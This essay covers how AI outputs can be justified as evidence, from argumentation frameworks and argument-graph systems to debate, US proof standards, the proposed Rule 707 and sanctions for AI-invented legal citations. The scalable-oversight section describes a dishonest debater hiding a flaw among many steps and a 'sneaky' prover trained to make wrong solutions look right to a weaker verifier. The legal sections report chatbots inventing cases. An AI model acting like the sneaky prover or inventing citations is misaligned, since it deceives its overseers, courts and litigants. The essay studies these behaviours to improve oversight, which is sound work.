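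They tested the prompt on four open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,618 yes/no questions from law, medicine and finance. Average accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 78.6% for a chain-of-thought prompt and 80.9% for a prompt that asked only for the answer. The 3-point lead over the answer-only prompt is modest, and more than a third of it comes from a set of only 94 questions about hearsay evidence, on which the new prompt scored 54.5%.

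It isn't clear that better arguments produced the gain. Qian and colleagues measured the quality of the justifications with software that searches for surface features. An answer gets full marks for connecting its conclusion to evidence if it has at least three phrases such as "based on" or "according to" and one sign of analysis, which can be just a heading. The faulty argument about the man could pass that test with a few changes of wording. All six of their measures correlated with accuracy, but the highest correlation (0.42) was for stating the answer explicitly. They calculated these correlations from 90,608 outputs, exactly twice the number that four models, seven prompting methods and 1,618 questions would produce.

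The most suspicious result came from removing the instructions about presentation. Average accuracy fell to 51.0%, and accuracy on the financial questions fell to 35.1%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Losing a few headings shouldn't lower accuracy that much, since chain-of-thought prompting scored 92.7% on the same questions without them. More likely, the scoring software couldn't find a yes or no in many of the answers and marked them wrong. The removed instructions included the one to end with "My answer is", and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers extracted the answers. The chain-of-thought prompt didn't specify an answer format either, so unreadable answers may also account for some of the new prompt's 5.3-point advantage.

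Stating the conclusion first may still help readers, because they know from the start what the evidence is supposed to show. But Qian and colleagues warn that an orderly justification can make a wrong answer more convincing. Their prompt also has no place for exceptions.

### Two kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting defeater* contradicts the conclusion, while an *undercutting defeater* is only a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it.

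Suppose the woman's record lists her weight as 58 kg because a clinic's scale gave that reading. If a hospital then weighs her on an accurate scale and gets 64 kg, the new reading rebuts the claim that she weighs 58 kg. If a technician instead discovers that the clinic's scale was broken, the discovery undercuts the claim. She may well weigh 58 kg, but the clinic's reading is no longer evidence of it.

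The doctor should respond differently in the two cases. If the patient weighs 64 kg and her creatinine is normal, she meets only one criterion and her label dose is 5 mg. If the scale was broken, the doctor doesn't yet know which dose the label supports and needs to weigh her again. A program that checks citations would find nothing wrong in either case, because the record does list her weight as 58 kg.

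### Working out which arguments survive

Defeaters can themselves face objections, so it isn't always obvious which arguments are left standing. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a way to work this out from a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The calculation ignores what the arguments are about. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks every one of that argument's attackers. The *grounded extension* is the set that results from starting with nothing and repeatedly collecting every argument that the current set defends:

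$$E_0=\varnothing,\qquad E_{k+1}=\{a : \text{for every } b \text{ that attacks } a,\ \text{some argument in } E_k \text{ attacks } b\}$$

The calculation stops when a round changes nothing. Suppose the woman's record gives rise to three arguments:

- **A:** She has atrial fibrillation, is 82 and weighs 58 kg, so her dose is 2.5 mg.
- **B:** The record lists a clot in her leg, so the two-of-three rule doesn't apply. (B attacks A.)
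- **C:** The clot dates from 2019 and its treatment has ended, so it isn't the reason for this prescription. (C attacks B.)

The calculation goes like this:

1. It starts with no accepted arguments.
2. C has no attackers, so it enters the set. A and B stay out, because each has an attacker that nothing in the empty set attacks.
3. A enters, because its only attacker is B and C attacks B. B stays out, because nothing attacks C.
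4. Another round gives the same set, so the grounded extension is {A, C} and the dose is 2.5 mg.

A fourth argument, **D**, could be that a hospital scale showed 64 kg this morning, so she meets only one criterion and her dose is 5 mg. A and D attack each other because they rely on incompatible weights. C is still accepted first and still rules out B, but no accepted argument attacks either A or D. The calculation therefore stops at {C} and supports neither dose. This is sensible, since somebody should weigh her again. If she turns out to have been wearing a heavy coat and boots on the hospital scale, that is a fifth argument, which attacks D, and A is accepted again.

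*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) recommends argumentation frameworks for law because they can handle exceptions. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based program that checks whether police forces may share data under European law. If the rules conflict, the program reports a contradiction and refers the problem to an expert. If facts are missing, it asks the user for the ones most likely to settle the question.

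Dung's method guarantees that a given list of arguments and attacks has exactly one grounded extension, in which no two arguments attack each other. It doesn't guarantee that the arguments have true premises. If doctors found the clot last week, C is false, but the grounded extension still includes C and A. The method also doesn't guarantee that the list of objections is complete. If nobody mentions the clot, A has one fewer attacker.

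Software can do the calculation reliably, but language models still make many mistakes when they attempt it. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,440 problems in a more detailed version of Dung's system. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% completely, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0%. (They didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.) Even Gemini solved only 57.5% of the problems about where the support for a claim failed and which attacks were responsible, although it usually got most of the parts right. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on such problems raised its overall success rate from 20.4% to 53.3%. On problems that involved building or changing arguments to reach a required result, its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, but on those that involved analysing existing arguments, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

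### Language models that supply the arguments

Recent systems therefore divide the work. A language model writes the arguments, and ordinary software calculates the verdict. Most of them use degrees of strength instead of simple acceptance. In the design that *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) introduced, a model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A common formula for combining them takes the supporting strengths $s_i$ and the attacking strengths $t_j$ and computes

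$$v_s=1-\prod_i(1-s_i),\qquad v_a=1-\prod_j(1-t_j)$$

A claim that starts at a neutral 0.5 ends at $0.5+0.5\,(v_s-v_a)$.

The formula suits questions where reasons add up, but it can go badly wrong with strict exceptions. Suppose three arguments for giving a patient apixaban each have strength 0.7, and one argument against, that the patient is bleeding, has strength 0.9. Then $v_s = 1-0.3^3 = 0.973$ and $v_a = 0.9$, so the claim ends at about 0.54, slightly in favour of the drug. But active bleeding rules out apixaban however many reasons favour it. In Dung's framework, an argument is not accepted if even one attack on it goes unanswered.

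The table compares the best results from three recent studies with the best result that each reports for a model used without an argument graph.

| Study | Task | With argument graph | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* | Claims that are true, false or uncertain | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| The same study | Real-world claims from fact-checkers | 47.1% | 48.5% |
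| Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* | Treatments for a brain tumour | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* | Outcomes of debates and discussions | 78.4% | 77.0% |

Accuracy hardly changes, so the reason to use these systems is what people can do with the graph. A fixed formula computes the verdict from the arguments and their strengths, so anyone can recalculate it, or change an argument and see what happens. A chain of thought doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the stated reasoning. However, the network that writes the arguments and sets their strengths is as opaque as any other, and Freedman and colleagues' system doesn't tie its arguments to sources.

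Their results also suggest that the strengths can fail to reflect the quality of the arguments. They trained a model to assign strengths that lead to correct verdicts. The strengths from the version that scored 67.7% matched the expected ranking of good and bad arguments less closely (a correlation of 0.71) than the untrained model's did (0.88). Another version, trained on rankings as well, reached 0.92, but its accuracy on the same claims fell to 58.4%.

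Dejl and colleagues address a different weakness, that a model can argue one way for one patient and another way for the next. Their system reads clinical guidelines once and builds a graph of arguments for each treatment. Each argument has a condition, such as a limit on how disabled the patient is, and software deletes the arguments whose conditions don't apply to a particular patient. A doctor's correction to an argument carries over to every later patient who meets its condition. The researchers tested the system on nine treatments for 360 invented patients, but the share of recommendations that matched the expert-reviewed labels ranged from 44% to 88% depending on the settings. The scoring was also lenient because the ranges that counted as correct overlapped. A score of exactly 0.5, which the best version gives a treatment when no argument applies to the patient, may have matched all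 three of "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

Han and colleagues asked models to predict outcomes such as whether a petitioner won in the US Supreme Court. Their graph-based method was 78.4% accurate, but much of that accuracy came from a separate model that estimates the probability of each outcome directly. That model scored 77.0% alone, and the graph started from its estimate. When they replaced the estimate with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8%, about the same as the language model's direct answer (74.4%). The graph helped most when the first estimate was close to even. When the confidence of that estimate was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

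They also tried Dung's method on retrieved evidence, using a model to decide which items contradict each other and which is more credible. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but according to the article below it, the man had torn his oesophagus by vomiting. The model answered yes when it read the passages without a graph, and no with a graph in which the body of the article attacked the headline. A quotation from the headline would have been exact and relevant, but the rest of the article would still have defeated it.

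Such conflicts were uncommon, or at least the software seldom found them. With ten items of evidence per question, the grounded extension contained all ten for 73% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset, so in those cases it gave the model no basis for preferring one item over another.

### Training a second model to object

An argument graph needs someone to supply the objections, and in 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed giving that job to a rival AI system. In a *debate*, two systems argue about an answer before a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the system that wins. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. If the assistant leaves out the clot in the woman's leg, its opponent can simply point to that line of the record, and the doctor only has to read it.

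A dishonest debater might defend a false claim by splitting the argument for it into so many steps that nobody can find the flawed one. Prover-estimator debate, a theoretical design from 2025, aims to reduce this risk.

Early experiments found that debate helped judges most when they couldn't see the text the debaters were quoting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then gave its opinion, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

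| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B was 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Such a change raises an argument's likelihood ratio because a case for a wrong answer becomes less likely to succeed.

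In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that an objection is only useful if it contains something the judge would have missed and the judge then checks it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit with less computation. These results all come from code and puzzles with definite answers, and results on medical records might be different.

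Another study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgments in five experiments with 507 participants, but more than 40 experiments with weaker models as judges gave results ranging from significant improvements to declines. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some evidence that debaters do better when they argue for the answer they would have given anyway. This would favour the truth only if the models' own answers are usually right.

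*Prover-verifier training* tries to make a model's own argument easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues published a well-known version in 2024, which uses maths problems with known answers:

1. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. In some rounds its instructions are to be helpful, and in others to be "sneaky", which means writing a wrong solution that looks right.
2. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones.
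3. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.
4. The process repeats, so the verifier keeps learning from new tricks and the helpful prover learns to write steps that a weak reader can follow.

Elasky and colleagues point out that this optimises how easy the reasoning is to follow, not whether the conclusion is true. In a maths problem the two are closely related, because everything the verifier needs is on the page. A verifier that read only the assistant's argument for 2.5 mg could check the count of criteria, but would need the patient's record to detect the clot.

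## What must be proved in court, and with what evidence?

Judges and jurors are in much the same position as that verifier. They didn't see the events, and in American courts they mostly decide from the evidence the parties bring. The law therefore needs rules for what happens when that evidence is thin.

Suppose the 82-year-old man whose label dose was 5 mg of apixaban took 2.5 mg on the assistant's advice, had a stroke and sued the hospital. He carries the *burden of proof*, which means he has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in his favour and then persuade the jury. If he produces no evidence, the hospital wins without having to prove that its dose was right.

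The *standard of proof* is how strongly the evidence must favour a claim before a court may accept it. American courts commonly use three.

| Standard | Typical use | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil claims, including the man's | Over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's rights, confining someone to a psychiatric hospital | Perhaps 75% |
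| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | Perhaps 90% or more |

Courts generally refuse to put numbers on the two higher standards, so those percentages are only commentators' glosses. But a simple calculation shows why the standard should rise with the cost of a mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim against a defendant is true, $C_1$ the harm of wrongly finding against him and $C_0$ the harm of wrongly letting him off. Finding against him has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_1$, and letting him off has an expected cost of $pC_0$. Finding against him is the better choice when

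$$p>\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_0}$$

In a dispute over money, wrongly ruling for either side does about equal harm, so the threshold is ½. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. An AI system's output could therefore be enough for a civil judgment but fall far short of what a conviction requires.

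### The gatecrasher paradox

Treating the civil standard as only a probability above 50% leads to strange results. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, but hardly anyone thinks he should lose.

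Real courts have reached similar conclusions. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said a bus had forced her off the road at night. The defendant ran the only bus line licensed for that street, but the highest court in Massachusetts held that this wasn't enough to show the bus was the defendant's.

The narrow margin can't be the only problem with a judgment based on the head count alone. If the organisers sued all 1,000 spectators and won every case, the courts would make 499 mistakes, compared with 501 if the organisers lost every case. The organisers would also collect 1,000 admission fees when they were owed only 501. But if just 10 of the spectators had paid, the probability that any given spectator had not paid would be 99%, and many people would still object to the judgment.

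David Kaye suggested in 1979 that the lack of better evidence is informative. The organisers could have issued tickets or looked for witnesses, and a court may reasonably suspect a party that offers only a head count. This reasoning is sensible in real cases, but it doesn't solve the puzzle if no better evidence exists.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the particular defendant did. Testimony from a witness who saw him climb the fence has that connection, because his climbing caused the testimony, but the head count does not.

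Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) ask instead what the evidence would have been if the defendant had behaved differently. If one of the 990 gatecrashers had paid, there would have been 11 payers instead of 10, and the organisers would still have been 98.9% sure that he hadn't. A witness at the fence would probably have had nothing to report. They connect this with incentives, because spectators who expect courts to rely on head counts have almost no legal reason to pay. The philosopher Martin Smith offers a related test, which is whether a mistaken verdict would need an explanation. If an innocent man loses because of a witness, there must be an explanation, such as a lie or bad light, but if he loses because of the head count, none is needed, since some spectators did pay.

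Edward Cheng (2013) proposed that civil courts should compare how probable the evidence is under each side's account. A man's presence in the arena is equally likely whether he paid or climbed the fence, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the organisers haven't proved their case. This solves the problem neatly, but ignoring base rates can lead to serious errors. The face-reading network in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 19 (0.95/0.05), yet only about 16% of the people it flagged would have been criminals.

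Other writers are less troubled by the use of statistics. Frederick Schauer points out that even an eyewitness is only as good as our general experience of eyewitnesses. Courts also accept statistics in some cases where individual evidence is impossible to get. If a drug multiplies the risk of an illness by $R$, and nothing distinguishes the claimant from other patients, a common estimate of the probability that the drug caused his illness is

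$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

This estimate passes 50% when the drug more than doubles the risk, and some American courts have used doubling as a test of causation. If underdosing raised the risk of stroke by half, the estimate for the man with the stroke would be 0.5/1.5, or 33%, and he would need more evidence to show that the wrong dose probably caused his stroke.

### What a reliability figure can prove

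An AI output with only an accuracy figure behind it may look like the head count. Whether it really is like the head count depends on what the system responds to. Imagine that the rodeo organisers, with their original 501 gatecrashers, could use any of these programs:

| Program | Share of gatecrashers it flags | Share of payers it flags | Chance that a flagged spectator didn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
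| Flags everyone | 100% | 100% | 50.1% |
| Guesses from age | 80% | 20% | 80.1% |
| Reads video of the entrance | 95% | 5% | 95.0% |

A program that guesses from age easily meets the civil threshold. But if a young man it flagged had paid, it would still have flagged him, because he would have been just as young. On the accounts of Thomson and of Enoch and colleagues, its output is no better than the head count in this respect, even if age predicted payment 95% of the time. The video program's output, by contrast, depends on what this man did at the entrance.

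A statistic can be useful evidence against an individual. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the English Court of Appeal held that no rule prevents a jury from considering a case that depends entirely on a DNA match from an object at the scene. The strength of such a match is a probability, but the match concerns the defendant's own DNA, and it would almost certainly not have appeared if somebody else had left the sample.

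Reliabilism is based on how often a source is right, so it can't easily distinguish the age program from an equally accurate video program. To tell them apart, a court needs to know something about what causes each program's output. An expert could find this out without a complete explanation by altering the video, or the man's recorded age, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Rule 702 and *Daubert*

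Evidence has to be admissible before a jury can weigh it. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs testimony from experts. Besides having suitable qualifications, the expert has to meet four conditions, and the party offering the testimony must show that each is more likely than not satisfied. If the man calls a pharmacologist to testify that his dose should have been 5 mg, they work like this:

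- **702(a):** The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury. Few jurors know how doctors choose a dose of apixaban.
- **702(b):** The testimony has enough facts or data behind it. The pharmacologist needs the man's diagnosis, age, weight and creatinine.
- **702(c):** Reliable principles and methods produced the testimony. The label's two-of-three rule qualifies, but "over 80, half the dose" probably doesn't.
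- **702(d):** The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. An expert who knows the rule but miscounts the man's criteria fails here.

A judge in a criminal trial can admit an expert's opinion because its method is more likely than not reliable. The jury must then decide whether all the evidence proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Rule 702 took its present shape from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine an expert's method and suggested five factors: whether the method can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The Court meant the list to be flexible, and in 1999 it extended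 the judge's gatekeeping duty to experts outside science.

None of the five factors requires a causal explanation of each output. A validated blood test could do well on all of them even if the chemist couldn't explain every step of the reaction. However, in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court held that a judge may reject an opinion if only the expert's say-so connects it to the data. An answer that a language model gives without support has the same weakness.

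### Machine output without an expert

If the pharmacologist used an AI system to reach her opinion, Rule 702 would apply to her reliance on it. The man's lawyer might instead print out an AI system's report that the hospital chose the wrong dose, and call the assistant who typed the question to introduce it as evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts evidence rules, describes a similar problem with face recognition, where the witness may have only "pressed the button" without knowing how the system works, and Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply.

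The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the published draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). The rule exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

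The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft in May 2025, with the Justice Department opposed. Public comments opened in August and closed in February 2026. The agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records more than 70 written comments and two hearings. The objections pulled in different directions:

- The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would obstruct evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Most of the people who commented thought that "machine-generated" was too broad.
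- Some critics thought the rule too narrow, because it did nothing about fabricated evidence whose AI origin a party denies.
- Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the necessary experts, or that developers would refuse to disclose how their products worked.
- In WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argued that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence. The danger is that a rule on how to admit machine output without an expert could encourage parties to dispense with experts.
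- Written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected to borrowing the vocabulary of human experts for models and algorithms, and asked for separate standards.
- The American Bar Association considered the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

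On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the draft but didn't propose a new round of public comment, preferring to consult technical experts in the autumn. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting of federal court rules, left the proposal for further study.

### An unexplainable process with a low error rate

The revised draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and keeps requirements that match the four in Rule 702. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give its opponent fair notice.

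Furman includes a draft note on how judges should apply the rule. Under this note, if nobody can explain how a process reached its result, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and uses validation studies, for example, to show that its error rate is low.

The exception would probably matter more than the general rule. Nobody can yet give a full causal account of how a large neural network reaches a particular answer, so a party relying on one would nearly always need validation studies. The draft note also sensibly directs judges to consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether the tests took place in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators had access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.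 An opponent should also receive enough information about how and why the process works. That information might help expose a program that guesses from age, which a low error rate alone wouldn't do.

Even if a judge admits an AI system's output, lawyers cannot cross-examine it as they would a human expert. They could ask a pharmacologist what she would have concluded if the patient had weighed less, and jurors could watch her answer. The draft note suggests that judges consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes. A better safeguard would be to let the opponent test the system on altered versions of the case. This would be a useful substitute for cross-examination, but only if the opponent could run the same version of the system with the same settings.

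Because a machine can't be cross-examined, people have also reached opposite conclusions about hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt who wants to extend the rule to statements by AI systems. He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, but the hearsay rule would usually stop the officer from repeating the same accusation made by an absent person.

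Bellin's proposal directly covers the officer's testimony, and he thinks the existing hearsay exceptions would let in the AI evidence that deserves admission. Some of those exceptions seem a poor fit. For example, courts admit certain statements against a speaker's interest because people seldom invent facts that could ruin them, but a language model has nothing comparable to lose. The residual exception, which requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, makes more sense for AI, but a judge applying it would still need evidence that the system was reliable.

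The committee's expert panels met in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and that the committee appeared split. Their difficulty isn't surprising, because the revised draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which might include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

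The committee also discussed a draft rule on deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI. Deepfakes raise a different problem, because even a perfectly reliable method of analysing a video is no use if the video is fake. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI rules. For now, parties can still try to offer AI output through a witness who knows nothing about how it works, and judges have to respond using rules written before this problem arose.

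### What a legal citation has to establish

Lawyers must support their claims about both the law and the facts. The statutes and higher-court decisions they cite help make the law what it is. In medicine, a cited clinical trial is only evidence about how a drug works, and the drug would work the same way if nobody had published the trial.

A court decision can contain exactly the words that a lawyer quotes and still fail to establish the lawyer's point. The court may have made the remark in passing, without needing it to decide the case. It may sit in another state, so its decisions don't bind the judge hearing the lawyer's case. A later court may have overruled the decision. Checking that the decision exists and contains the quotation will not reveal any of these problems.

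Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes lawyers responsible for checking the legal and factual claims they present to a court. A lawyer who signs or presents a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. Its factual claims must have supporting evidence, or the lawyer must identify them as likely to have it after further investigation.

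In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a lawyer cited a New York decision that ChatGPT had invented, and she couldn't supply a copy when the court asked for one. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on to confirm that they exist and are valid. The court referred her for possible discipline. Because the duty is to read the source, it applies whether the false citation came from a language model, a junior colleague or the lawyer's own memory.

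The courts have been reluctant to write special rules for lawyers who use AI. Baker Botts reports that the civil rules committee planned to discuss an AI certification under Rule 11 on 21 October 2026, and that the agenda materials recommended against the certification because judges already had the powers they needed. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports a similar approach in part of Virginia, where Judge Leonie Brinkema said that her court planned no standing orders on AI but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions.

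Lawyers sometimes have to disclose sources that hurt their own side. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most states follow in some form, a lawyer must tell the court about legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows is directly adverse, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. In the previous section's terms, this is a duty to disclose certain defeaters.

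The duty covers only law, not unhelpful facts, and only authorities that the lawyer knows about. Prosecutors have a separate constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. If a lawyer asks an AI tool to find support for an argument, the tool may return five real cases in favour and omit the binding decision against it. Every citation could still pass a check that the case supports the argument. Courts rely on the opposing lawyer to find most omissions of this kind, much as AI debate relies on a rival system. An opposing party who has no lawyer, or whose lawyer has little time, is less likely to find them.

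### Sanctions for invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely reported AI citation scandal in US courts, two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Penalties have since become much more serious. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), a lawyer cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The federal court in New York entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits.

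A default judgment punishes conduct and is not evidence that the client was in the wrong. It is harsh on a client who may not have known how the lawyer did his research. But false citations also waste the time of opposing lawyers and judges, who have to search for cases that don't exist.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions worldwide in which a court found, or strongly implied, that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It had about 120 entries in May 2025, more than 500 that November and over 1,000 in the first half of 2026. Many involve people who represented themselves. The database can't be used to work out how often AI invents legal authorities, because it leaves out cases nobody noticed and doesn't record how many filings used AI without trouble. Part of the growth may also come from judges looking harder.

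Spotting a misread source takes more expertise than catching an invented case, which anyone with a legal database can search for. Hindustan Times' *US judge slams lawyers for filing ‘blatant AI slop’* describes an order of 4 November 2026 by Judge Mark Pittman in Texas. Three lawyers had asked the court to release a client before his sentencing for voting offences. They argued that the sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months in prison, and they disclosed that an AI tool had helped with parts of the motion. Pittman called their argument "an abysmal reading of the statute" and threatened sanctions. One of the lawyers said that he had personally written and reviewed the filings, and that a judge's disagreement with an argument doesn't make it misconduct. He is right about the general principle, and disclosing the use of AI gave the court some warning, but disclosure can't make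 up for an argument that the statute doesn't support.

### How accurate legal research tools are

Companies sell research tools that search real legal databases, partly to prevent invented citations. The most detailed public test of the leading products is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale. In 2024 they put about 200 questions to several tools and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly presented a source as supporting a statement.

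By that measure, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its responses and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Only 65% of the Lexis responses and 42% of the Westlaw responses were accurate. The rest, apart from the hallucinations, were incomplete answers or refusals. In one case, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current law on abortion restrictions. *Casey* is a real decision that established that test, but the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022.

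Even the lower rate would be a serious problem over a whole piece of research. If errors were independent, ten answers in a row would all be free of hallucinations only about 16% of the time at the lower rate and 2% at the higher one.

The products have changed since 2024, and later results look better. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three specialised legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on about 200 questions of US law. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT gave correct answers about as often as the specialised tools but was worse at citing suitable authorities.

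The difference between 65% and 78% doesn't measure progress, because Vals used different questions and combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the presentation, and neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part. Both tests also predate the strongest models of 2026. The comparison with lawyers is still useful, because it shows that a tool can outperform people on average while making many mistakes. But that average is of little help to a judge who receives a brief, because a single overruled case can decide a motion.

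## What reasons are owed to a person affected by a decision?

Trial judges also have to defend their conclusions, in written opinions that set out the facts, the law and how the law applies. An appeal court normally reviews the opinion without asking what else the judge was thinking. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) uses this comparison to argue that technical explanations give people the wrong kind of information. Górski points out that nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired, but explanations of AI decisions often offer something similar. A refused borrower needs the facts of the case, the relevant contract terms and law, and an argument that connects them. Górski also notes that a Polish court can't justify a judgment just by reporting that an expert reached the same conclusion, and he would hold a bank that buys credit scores from another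 company to the same standard.

If courts always ignored what caused a decision, a second model could write a good argument for each one, and nobody would need to know what had produced the decision. American law comes close to ignoring the causes of judges' decisions, but not those of government agencies' decisions.

### When the real reason matters

An American appeal court can uphold a correct judgment even if the trial judge gave a wrong reason for it. But some influences on a judge do invalidate a judgment. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried a man for possessing alcohol and earned a fee only if he convicted. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction regardless of the evidence, because the defendant had a right to an impartial judge. Courts can ignore most of what influences a judge partly because rules on bias and conflicts of interest exclude the worst influences in advance.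 A model that has learned to score people lower because of their postcode has not been screened in this way unless somebody has tested it.

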